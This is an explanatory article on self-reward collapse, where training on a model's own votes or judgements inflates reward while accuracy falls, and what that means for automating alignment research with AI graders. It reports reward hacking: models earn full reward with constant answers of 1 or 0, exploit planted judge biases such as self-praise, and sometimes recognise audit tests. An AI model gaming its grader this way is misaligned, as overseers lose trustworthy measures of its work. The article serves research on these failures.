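# Self-reward collapse and plans to automate alignment research with AI-generated feedback

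## Plans to automate alignment research and where AI grading enters them

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems follow human intentions and values, and how to tell whether they do. Much of it looks like other machine-learning work. Researchers train models to lie less, build tests that tempt models to misbehave, examine the inside of their networks, and look for ways that people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Some developers want AI to take over much of this work. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described the goal of building a system aligned well enough to help people solve the remaining alignment problems.

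The main reason to automate alignment research is speed. AI models now help to build their own successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether they can speed up alignment research too. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) describes what happens if they cannot: AI labour accelerates capabilities work, safety work still depends on a small number of slow humans, and the humans run out of time. Carlsmith also argues, more abstractly, that a system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any person. Anyone who could build the superintelligence unaided could therefore build the research system first and use its help. The argument is sound if people can recognise good alignment research when a machine produces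 it. Carlsmith treats the difficulty of doing so as perhaps the most fundamental obstacle, even for AI systems that are not working against their developers.

### The staged plan

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) outline the plan in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* before criticising it. They picture AI development as a numbered sequence of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent N+1. Their work ends in an overall safety assessment, a judgement based on all the evidence of how likely Agent N+1 is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues use "safe" to mean that the model is not scheming, where scheming is covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then joins the work on Agent N+2.

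Agent 0 must not be scheming, because every later assessment builds on research that it helped to produce. Each step up in capability must also be small enough that the old agent can do the work of aligning the new one. If the new agent is going to do alignment research too, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to evaluate that research well enough to judge the next agent.

People do less of the work at each step. Early on, agents improve scores on alignment tests, generate new test environments and monitor other models, while people choose the targets, decide how far a result holds outside the experiment, and write the assessment. Later, the agents invent research approaches and metrics, and increasingly write the assessments. People then allocate resources and evaluate the results, a role that Bowkis and colleagues compare to a funding body's. They object that even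 agents with no hidden objective could lead a developer to a confident but wrong assessment.

The outline draws on three earlier proposals. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed building a "minimum viable product" for alignment, a system just aligned and capable enough to speed up the research that would solve the rest of the problem. Clymer's 2025 version explicitly aims to replace human safety researchers, and would hand their work to AI agents once the agents are both more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. Carlsmith would first automate the research that experiments or formal proofs can check, then use the automated labour to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work, which people can now evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it.

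### How much of the work AI does in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to the definition quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. AI does at least large parts of more than 90% of the work under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured runs without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the company calculated these shares from its own Slack messages and other internal documents, so they depend on how it classified its own tasks.

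In November, the nonprofit evaluator METR published an outside estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to The Indian Express' summary of the findings, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate also concerns progress on "well specified tasks", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and alignment research is often not well specified.

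All these figures cover AI research in general. The indicator for safety work is rougher. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research went to safety, and about 12% where AI itself ran the research. Anthropic calls both figures conservative because it classed work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. *Alignment is not solved*, Leike's essay looking back on 2025 at Anthropic, gives more concrete detail on alignment. By the end of that year, Claude wrote almost all the research code, ran standard experiments mostly by itself, and did most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test. It could also pass the alignment team's interview on research brainstorming.

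Leike adds that researchers spend only a very small fraction of their time on decisions of taste, such as which idea deserves a month of work. But OpenAI, describing its own research in 2026, expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort as automation proceeds, and to become the bottlenecks. Once agents write the code and run the experiments, most of the remaining work is judgement, and developers under time pressure will want to automate that too.

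### Rewards, labels and weights

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a scoring rule gives it a number (the reward), and an algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After many thousands of rounds, the model is good at producing outputs that score highly, which may or may not be what the developer wanted, depending on the rule.

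The most dependable rules use a verifiable reward, where a program compares the model's final answer with an answer key or runs its code against a set of tests. Where no such check exists, developers have long asked people to grade or compare outputs, which is slow and expensive. AI feedback replaces these people with an AI grader, a language model that scores or ranks its own outputs, a copy's or another model's. Developers may give the grader a written rubric or even the correct answers.

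A label-free reward uses neither correct answers nor human grades. Suppose a model answers the same math problem sixteen times, and eleven of the answers are 42. A rule that rewards agreement gives those eleven a score of 1 and the other five a score of 0, even if the correct answer is 41.

Other label-free rewards are subtler. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe one that their AI agents devised for a model that must pick the better of two chat replies. The model sees each pair twice, in both orders. Let *p* be the probability that it prefers the reply listed first in the original order, and *q* the probability that it prefers the reply listed first after the swap. Its score on the pair is

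(1 − |*p* − (1 − *q*)|) × |2*p* − 1|

The left-hand factor is highest when the verdict stays the same after the swap, and the right-hand factor is highest when the model is confident. With *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.05, the score is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. A model that prefers the worse reply just as consistently, with *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.95, also scores 0.9. The formula measures consistency and confidence, which help only to the extent that the model's consistent opinions are already mostly right.

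### Four places for an AI grader

An automated research programme can put an AI grader to work at four points.

| Place | What the grader scores | What follows from the score | Does it change weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for research skill | Plans, code or reports from a model in training | Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely | Yes |
| Filter on proposals | Ideas for experiments | High-scoring ideas get staff and computing time | No, it selects |
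| Reviewer of results | Finished experiments and write-ups | Accepted results join the evidence | No, it selects |
| Judge of the next model | The new model's behaviour in tests | The developer deploys it, holds it back or trains it further | No, unless its scores feed back into training |

Carlsmith points out that anyone who can evaluate a kind of work can train directly on that evaluation, using it as the reward. Research skills such as planning a study have no answer key, so the evaluation has to come from people or from a model, and only a model can supply hundreds of thousands of evaluations.

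Once agents produce more ideas than anyone can try, something has to filter them. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research, including choosing which directions to fund, among the tasks that people supervise badly. To get around poor research taste, Leike suggests letting models try many things, including dull ones, then filtering the findings and having models replicate the most interesting ones several times. This shifts the burden from filtering proposals to reviewing results, where something still has to decide which findings are interesting.

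Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person, according to Mint. The system looks for dangerous conduct rather than bad science, but a research programme with the same proportions would leave nearly all of its peer review to AI graders.

Automated auditing, as Leike calls it, is a working example of using AI to judge the next model. An auditor model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving. A separate judge model then scores the record of the interaction. Leike considers this the best available measure of alignment, "albeit very imperfect", and Anthropic's models improved a great deal on it between May and November 2025. Some models show signs of recognising that they are being tested, but Leike's team estimated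 that this effect was minor.

Training a model on a grader's scores exploits the grader's mistakes more than using the scores to select proposals does. Training consults the grader repeatedly and moves the model towards whatever earns a high score, including outputs the grader scores too highly by mistake. Selection leaves the model unchanged, though the top-scoring proposal out of ten thousand is still likely to be one that the grader overrates. Selection can also turn into training without anyone quite deciding that it should. If a team fine-tunes a model on the proposals that passed the filter, the filter has become a reward. The same thing happens more slowly when a team adjusts its training data until the audit scores improve, and Leike reports that audit scores have guided Anthropic's work on reducing misalignment.

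### Tasks with and without a measurement

Some research needs no grader's opinion. An outcome-gradable task is a research task whose success can be scored by a measurement fixed in advance. The standard example is weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model (the weak teacher) supplies the training labels for a larger one (the strong student), as a stand-in for people supervising a system that is more capable than they are. The measurement is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, the share of the gap between a baseline and fully supervised performance that a method closes:

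PGR = (method − baseline) / (fully supervised − baseline)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong student reaches 80% when it trains on correct labels. A method that brings the student to 75% without those labels has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the student does no better than the teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. When the gap between those two levels is small, PGR is sensitive to measurement error. If training on correct labels brought the student to only 62%, an error of one percentage point in measuring the method's accuracy would change its PGR by 0.5.

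Wen and colleagues' agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers, and the swap-consistency method above reached 0.93. So a label-free reward can be useful, at least inside a method that also uses a weak teacher's labels. PGR measures how well a method works without the correct labels, but the researchers could calculate it only because they had those labels, which they withheld from the agents.

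Hard-to-supervise tasks, at the other end, lack clear criteria, and human judgement on them is systematically wrong. A task with vague criteria can still be easy to supervise. People label pictures of buses reliably, for example, though nobody can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus. Deciding whether a model that passes every honesty test will stay honest in deployment is much harder to supervise, because experts disagree, they may share the same mistaken assumption, and the only conclusive experiment is to deploy the model and risk the dishonesty they want to prevent. Leike writes that Anthropic made little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks of this kind in 2025, despite a good deal of effort.

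He does not think this blocks the plan, because researchers have made many areas of alignment measurable. PGR measures how well weak-to-strong supervision works, and automated auditing measures the alignment of released models. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) adds ten failures that public benchmarks can score, including deception and sycophancy. His reply has force, but these measurements differ in kind. PGR compares a model's answers with correct ones, whereas an audit score is a judge model's opinion, so an agent that works to improve its audit score is optimizing against an AI grader.

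### The failure in question

Self-reward collapse is the point in training when a reward computed from the model's own outputs keeps rising while the model's accuracy falls. By then, training mostly makes the model more confident in answers it already favoured, including wrong ones.

Researchers know self-reward collapse from mathematics, where the model trains without an answer key but the experimenters have one and can see accuracy start to fall. There are reasons to doubt that the failure would carry over unchanged to automated alignment research. Sixteen solutions to an equation can agree on a number, but sixteen research plans have no final answer to agree on, so the reward would have to come from a grader's opinion. That grader can be a different model with different blind spots, and a grader used only to filter, review or judge work does not retrain anything. However, the failure would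 be harder to detect in research. An experimenter with an answer key can stop training when accuracy peaks, but nobody has a key for a hard-to-supervise task, so the rising reward may be the only measure available.

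## What happens when a model's own judgement is its reward

The simplest way to train a language model on its own judgement is to reward it for giving its most common answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this loop on math problems:

1. Draw 16 problems from the training set.
2. Have the current model write 32 solutions to each problem.
3. Take the most common final answer to each problem as its label.
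4. Give each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label, and 0 if it does not.
5. Make one small update to the weights, then return to step 1 with the adjusted model.

Voting works because correct solutions reach the same answer while mistakes tend to scatter. If 40% of the solutions to a problem are right and the other 60% scatter over a dozen wrong answers, the vote produces the right label even though most solutions are wrong. Training on that label teaches the model to reach in one attempt an answer it could previously reach reliably only by voting. However, unlike a fixed answer key, the labels come from the current model, so they can change as training changes the model.

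### How the vote sharpens an answer

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this loop does to a single problem (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. If training continued on the same label until it reached the best possible trade-off, the new probability would be

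*p*′ = *p*·e^(1/β) / (*p*·e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether the answer is right or wrong. With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72. Suppose the model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, the correct answer 30% of the time and other answers 10% of the time. Three full updates change the shares as follows.

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
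|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| 3 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

The average reward on this problem is the share of solutions that match the majority answer, so it rises from 0.60 to 0.97 while accuracy falls from 30% to 2%. The same effect, which researchers call sharpening, would have raised accuracy to 97% if the majority answer had been correct.

He and colleagues prove that *p* approaches 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that every update increases its share. The first assumption requires enough solutions per problem that chance does not change the majority answer. They checked both assumptions in experiments.

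The table shows the direction of training but gives little indication of its speed, because real training steps are much smaller than the full updates it lists. The model takes one step on each batch and then votes again, so *p* moves only part of the way to *p*′. Shafayat and colleagues set their penalty at 0.001. With β = 0.001, a single full update would put practically all the probability on the majority answer, but their runs took hundreds of steps.

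Sharpening also cannot explain a complete collapse. Suppose a model starts out giving its majority answer 60% of the time on each of 100 problems, and that answer is right on 70 of them. On the other 30, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time. Average accuracy is then 51% at the start, and fully sharpening every problem raises it to 70%. Accuracy can end up below 70% only if, on some problems, the majority changes from a right answer that the vote was rewarding to a wrong one.

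### Accuracy rises, then falls

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights and extra training in mathematics, on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition papers. On two of the sets, training on votes did about as well as training on true labels. The third set, DAPO, is harder and contains 17,398 problems, mostly from competitions. On DAPO, accuracy with votes at first rose as fast as with true labels, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training on true labels kept producing slow gains. At its peak, the model trained on votes had about twice its original accuracy and reached 75% of the final performance of the model trained on true labels.

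As accuracy fell, the reward jumped. By step 1,200 the model was ending its response to every problem with the answer 1, after a stretch of incoherent text. If every solution to every problem ends in 1, every vote is unanimous and every solution earns the maximum reward, the same as if the model had solved every problem correctly. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) pointed out the same loophole with the answer 0 in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*.

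The number of steps before collapse depends on the problems and the model. Votes had done well on two problem sets, but training also collapsed on one of them, a set of 12,000 problems, when Shafayat and colleagues made more than two passes through it. Qwen3-14B-Base, which is twice as large and was trained differently, also collapsed on DAPO.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also found this failure on science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on majority votes. It improved for a while, collapsed after about 500 steps, and by step 846 was answering 0 to everything. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose in its working but gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel under a constant torque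 and friction, it wrote the correct formula but also answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward despite their wrong final answers.

The model could still do the physics and chemistry, but training had given it a habit in how it wrote its final answer, and this habit overrode the reasoning before it. A person who read the working would notice the problem at once, but the reward depended only on the final answer.

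### Other rewards fail in other ways

Majority voting needs a final answer to count. Other label-free rewards use the probabilities a model assigns to its own tokens, the words and word fragments it writes. He et al. compared five rewards on the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the DAPO problems.

| Reward | What scores highly | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most common one | Accuracy declined gradually |
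| Self-certainty | Strong preferences among possible next tokens, averaged over the solution | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability | A high probability for the solution as a whole | Solutions became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token, on average | Solutions filled up with repeated text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the tokens written | Solutions filled up with repeated text |

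The reward formulas explain the failures. A solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it and shorter solutions score higher. The two entropy rewards are averages, which a model can raise by repeating a phrase it is sure about. Majority voting and self-certainty have neither of these loopholes, and they lasted longest.

He et al. then tried to prevent the collapse by varying, for each reward, the randomness of the model's answers, the number of solutions per problem, the amount of data behind each update and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Some of these choices delayed the decline considerably, but it eventually occurred under nearly every setting. A long run that combined the most stabilising choices still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the problems. He et al. conclude that collapse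 is a fundamental limit of these rewards and that better engineering will not remove it.

The results for other models are more mixed. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, failed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B failed by step 200. But for another 1.5B Qwen model, already trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, the rewards stayed more than 80% accurate for the whole run. The experiment does not show whether it would have collapsed later. Rahman and colleagues also found that majority voting brought lasting gains only to a model specialised in math, while self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried.

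He and colleagues measured how long seven models lasted under majority voting. Those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on true labels, so how long a model lasts seems to reflect how good its judgement on the task was to begin with.

### Two different failures

The failure described by the theorem is different from the collapse to a constant answer. In the table above, a model becomes certain of a wrong answer to one problem, which can happen even if it trains only on that problem. In the experiments that ended with 1 or 0, a single answer spread to all the problems and replaced correct answers as well as wrong ones.

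He and colleagues isolated the confident error by training on one problem at a time. They did this for 25 problems, using the trajectory-level entropy reward, and tracked the model's most likely answer. That answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer.

Collapse across a whole dataset depended on how many problems the model trained on. He and colleagues ran majority-vote training for 600 steps on sets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. The model collapsed in every run with 512 or more problems and in none with 128 or fewer. They repeated the runs on the three smallest sets with different random seeds and got the same result. With 32 problems, the votes became nearly unanimous and accuracy held up.

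This needs explaining, because more data usually makes training safer. He and colleagues suggest that a small training set leads the model to memorise answers to particular problems, while a large one forces a broader change. In support, they found that training on 512 problems moved the model's outputs about twice as far from the original as training on 32 did. Shafayat and colleagues add that the model soon stops learning from a small set. Once all 32 solutions the model samples for a problem give the same answer, they get the same reward, so comparing them teaches it nothing more. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the votes are still divided. Neither explanation shows why the model ends up giving the same answer to different problems.

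### Why one answer spreads

A model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update for one problem also changes its answers to others. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows how this can turn a slight bias into a universal answer. In Ding's simplified model each problem has two possible answers, A and B. The model's leaning on problem *i* is

*z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + λ*v*

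A positive *z*ᵢ favours A and a negative one favours B. The first term, *u*ᵢ, is specific to problem *i*. The second term contains a bias *v* that all the problems share, and λ is the strength of its effect. In a language model, *v* could stand for anything that moves all answers in the same way, such as a preference for a particular number.

If the model votes with three solutions per problem, the average pull of training on a problem is

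*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

where *p* is the probability of answer A. The pull is always towards the current majority. It is strongest when the majority has about 79% of the probability, and weakens beyond that because there is little left to gain.

Now suppose that half the problems lean towards A and half towards B, each giving its preferred answer 62% of the time. Each half pulls *v* towards its preferred answer with a strength of 0.058, so the pulls cancel out and *v* doesn't move. Then chance moves *v* slightly towards A. The problems that lean towards A now give A 65% of the time and their pull grows to 0.067, while those that lean towards B give B only 60% of the time and their pull shrinks to 0.047. As a result, *v* moves further towards A, which widens the difference again. If this goes on for long enough, the problems that leaned towards B start giving A more often than B, and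 their votes then reward A too.

The feedback stops once the majority on each problem is above 79%. Beyond that point, a small shift towards A weakens the pull of the problems that lean towards A, and the imbalance fades. Whether one answer spreads therefore depends on how fast the model sharpens on each problem compared with how fast the shared bias grows.

The number of problems matters because it slows only one side of the race. With twice as many problems, the model visits each one half as often, so each *u*ᵢ changes half as fast. The shared bias receives a contribution from every problem in every batch, so it grows as fast as before and has twice as long to do so. Ding derives an approximate critical number of problems, above which one answer takes over:

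*N*꜀ ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²*G*)

Here δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, and *G* is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling the strength of the shared bias cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In this simplified model, problems never collapse if they all start above 79%, however many there are.

Ding's simulations reproduced the pattern. In one set of runs, the initial majority was right on 80% of the problems, and the critical number of problems was about 536. With fewer problems, accuracy stayed near 80%. With more, the reward rose to 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance when there are two answers. The critical number depends on λ, which Ding chose, and it ran from 60 to 5,750 across the values of λ that Ding tried. The figure of 536 is therefore not evidence for the theory, even though it is close to the range in which He and colleagues saw collapse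 begin.

An experiment on a small neural network gives better evidence. The network read six digits and judged whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained it on true labels, then switched to majority votes. The ordinary network often collapsed, and did so more often when there were more problems. Ding then built a second version that also read the digits with the two halves swapped and subtracted one output from the other, which cancelled any bias that shifted both outputs equally. This version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back in, the collapses returned, and with a strong enough bias almost every run failed. This shows that the shared bias caused the collapse in this network.

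Ding's work does not give a safe number of problems for a language model. Ding tested no pretrained language models, and the theory underestimated the risk of collapse even in the small network. One version that in theory had almost no risk collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

Collapse may also be harder to notice than a constant answer. When Ding rewarded the network for using both answers equally often overall, the network did so, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on a different rule unrelated to the sums. A check for repeated answers would have missed this collapse.

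### When wrong votes still help

Wrong labels do less harm than the theorem suggests. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, and used those answers as training labels. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, but the model still improved on two separate sets of competition problems. Rahman et al. replaced some true labels with the model's most common wrong answer. On math and science, Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the labels wrong, though Llama models got worse at 50%.

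Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how this can happen. Each update sums the changes from all the problems in a batch. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest comes from the other problems. If the errors in those other contributions point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while the useful part of the signal adds up.

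To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated two updates from the same solutions, one using majority votes and one using true labels. They compared the updates' directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. After correcting for the chance selection of problems, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models. In the first training batch for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. They estimated that the update from the votes would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of these.

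The effect carried over to problems outside the training set. Of 134 difficult test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Only about 4% of the correct majority answers became wrong. Sharpening each problem separately could not have done this, since it never changes the majority answer. Training on some problems can therefore spread useful skills as well as bad habits to others through the weights they share.

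Training on true labels still worked better. On a wider test of 500 problems, the majority answer was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on true labels. The gap between the two methods was much smaller for single attempts, where votes raised accuracy by 23.7 percentage points and true labels by 26.2. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give its existing majority answer more consistently, as the sharpening account predicts. Some of the gain may also have come from something other than the votes, because Qwen models are known to improve even when trained on rewards unrelated to correctness.

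These runs were too short to rule out a later collapse. They covered 5,120 problems (20 steps of 256), whereas the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO had worked through between 6,400 and 9,600 when its accuracy peaked. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ. But Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors of successive steps were slightly correlated and built up slightly faster than random errors would. According to Ding, a small shared error is enough to start a collapse.

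Fixed labels and votes differ in more than their error rates. General-purpose Qwen models tolerated a majority of wrong labels on science questions when the labels were fixed, yet collapsed on science questions when votes supplied the labels. A fixed wrong label on one problem does not reward the model for answering the next one in the same way. With votes, a habit that spreads across problems changes the labels to match, so it earns more reward as it spreads. Shafayat and colleagues found training much more stable when a frozen copy of the original model supplied the votes, which fits this explanation.

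Even fixed labels do serious damage when their errors follow a common rule. When Wilson and colleagues reversed about 20% of the true rewards at random, the direction of the update did not change. They then reversed the same share according to length, marking the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, and the cosine fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% this way, it was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly away from correct answers. Other rewards with a consistent preference did less harm. The cosine was 0.98 for a reward model trained separately to score responses and 0.90 for a self-certainty reward. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail where many problems lead to the same misconception. A grader that overrated the same feature in every research plan would make similar errors.

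## Sorting research judgements by what could show them wrong

Training on votes collapses when the reward comes from the model being trained, training optimises against that reward many times, and no outside signal corrects it. An AI grader in a research programme may meet all three conditions or only some, depending on which model grades and what the developer does with the grades.

| Arrangement | Does the reward come from the model in training? | Does training optimise against it repeatedly? | Is there an outside signal? |
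|---|---|---|---|
| The current model votes on its own math answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| The current model grades its own research plans with a rubric | Yes | Yes | Only what the rubric adds |
| A frozen copy grades the plans | Only from its starting version | Yes | Only what the rubric adds |
| A different model grades the plans | No | Yes | The rubric, and whatever the other model knows better |
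| A grader picks the best plans, and nobody trains on them | Depends on the grader | No | Depends on the grader and the rubric |

A rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain, counts as an outside signal if it holds information the model in training lacks. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) took its rubrics from published papers, so the grader could compare each plan with choices real researchers had made. A rubric the model wrote from its own knowledge would add much less. Even with rubrics from papers, after about 120 training steps the grader's scores kept rising while a stronger model's scores began to diverge from them.

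Freezing the grader keeps its standards from changing when a habit spreads through the model. But the grader's mistakes don't change either, so the model can learn to exploit them over the course of training. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the proxy reward (the easily obtained score that training maximises) keeps rising after the expert reward (the trusted score it stands in for) has stopped rising.

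*Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) reports this failure in a system that writes its own problems, solves them and grades the solutions. With the grader frozen, the system improved at first but then began reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. Training the grader alongside the solver greatly reduced reward hacking, but progress still levelled off after several rounds, apparently because the grader's ability to verify solutions was limited.

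This seems to contradict Shafayat and colleagues, who found that votes from a frozen copy made training more stable. But their frozen copy gave each problem a label that the trained model's outputs could not change, whereas a frozen grader reads the model's new outputs, so the model can learn to write outputs that the grader overrates.

Using a different model as the grader does not remove this weakness. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted one bias at a time in a judge, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves, and tracked a clean score alongside the biased one. With the self-praise bias and a bias towards certain wording, the biased score rose on both datasets while the clean score fell or levelled off. In two of the eight settings the model never exploited the bias, perhaps because the rewarded behaviour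 was too rare to come up in training.

Selecting plans without training on them rules out sharpening and spreading habits, but repeated selection can still exploit the grader's mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes loops that revise an AI agent's skills and use a judge model to score the revisions. One revision raised the score without changing anything of substance, because it suited the judge's phrasing.

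Theory does not settle how much of the danger remains in these arrangements. He and colleagues explicitly exclude general self-rewarding, in which a model judges its own open-ended answers, from their analysis. Their theorem concerns rewards computed from vote counts or token probabilities, so it does not cover a grader's opinion of a research plan. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers optimistic guarantees, but it treats the judge's score as the log-probability the model assigns to its own response. This is the logarithm of the probability reward that made solutions too short in He and colleagues' experiments. The log-probability measures how likely the model was to write a plan, which may have little to do with its verdict after checking the plan against a rubric.

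### Repeated self-judging on open-ended tasks

In the best-known experiment, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. The researchers then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one.

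The model had not collapsed after two rounds of this. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. Its judging also improved slightly without new grading examples. It agreed with people about which of two answers was better 78.7% of the time before the two rounds and 81.7% afterwards. Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models in blind comparisons on 50 prompts.

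This is weaker evidence against collapse than it looks. The judge changed only once per round, whereas votes change after every training step, so the model had one chance to learn from a judge that self-judging had already altered. The loop also had outside help. People had ranked the answers behind the initial grading examples, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model every 200 steps to decide when to stop. The answers more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to score longer answers higher. Accuracy on a trivia benchmark fell from 35.5% to 31.9%.

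*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran four rounds with a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and controlled for length. Plain self-judging raised the win rate from 26.9% after the first round to 34.9% after the third, but the fourth round added only 0.6 points. To address this, the paper also trained the judge. The same model took on a third role as meta-judge, in which it compared pairs of its own judgements and picked the better one. This raised the final win rate to 39.4%.

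But the meta-judge became biased towards higher scores. It preferred the judgement that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. As a result, the judge learned to give higher scores. Its average score for answers from the original, untrained model rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7 after two rounds, even though those answers had not improved. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last.

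This is the closest that these experiments come to self-reward collapse. The reward became inflated, but the answers' win rate kept rising by GPT-4's grading, and the later rounds did not train the model's judging. Because GPT-4 is also an AI, any preference it shared with the trained model would have looked like progress. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found steady gains over four rounds in mathematics, where an answer key can confirm them. In that study, the model judged individual steps of its own reasoning, and its judging did not get worse.

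### When a self-grade carries information

Self-judging can help only if a model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this as the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the grader keeps − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are right, and then approves 50, of which 30 are right. Accuracy is 60% among the approved answers and 40% overall, so the gap is 20 percentage points. If the model approved right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, no matter how confident its verdicts were. Majority voting also has a gap whenever the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

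Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question, had the model grade them, and kept those with high grades. The improvement in accuracy varied greatly between tasks. The 72-billion-weight Qwen2 model solved small Sudoku puzzles in 8.8% of its attempts, and filtering raised this by 17 percentage points. The 7-billion-weight version gained nothing because it could not reliably check a grid, even though checking is much easier than filling one in. Checking a trivia answer mostly relies on the same memory as producing it, and no Qwen2 model gained as much as one point on trivia questions, although the largest answered 41% correctly.

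Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, did find a gap for facts. They taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. The wrong answers in this test came from outside the model. Song and colleagues' filter had the harder task of catching mistakes that the model had just made and presumably found plausible, and a model that grades its own work in a research programme has the same task.

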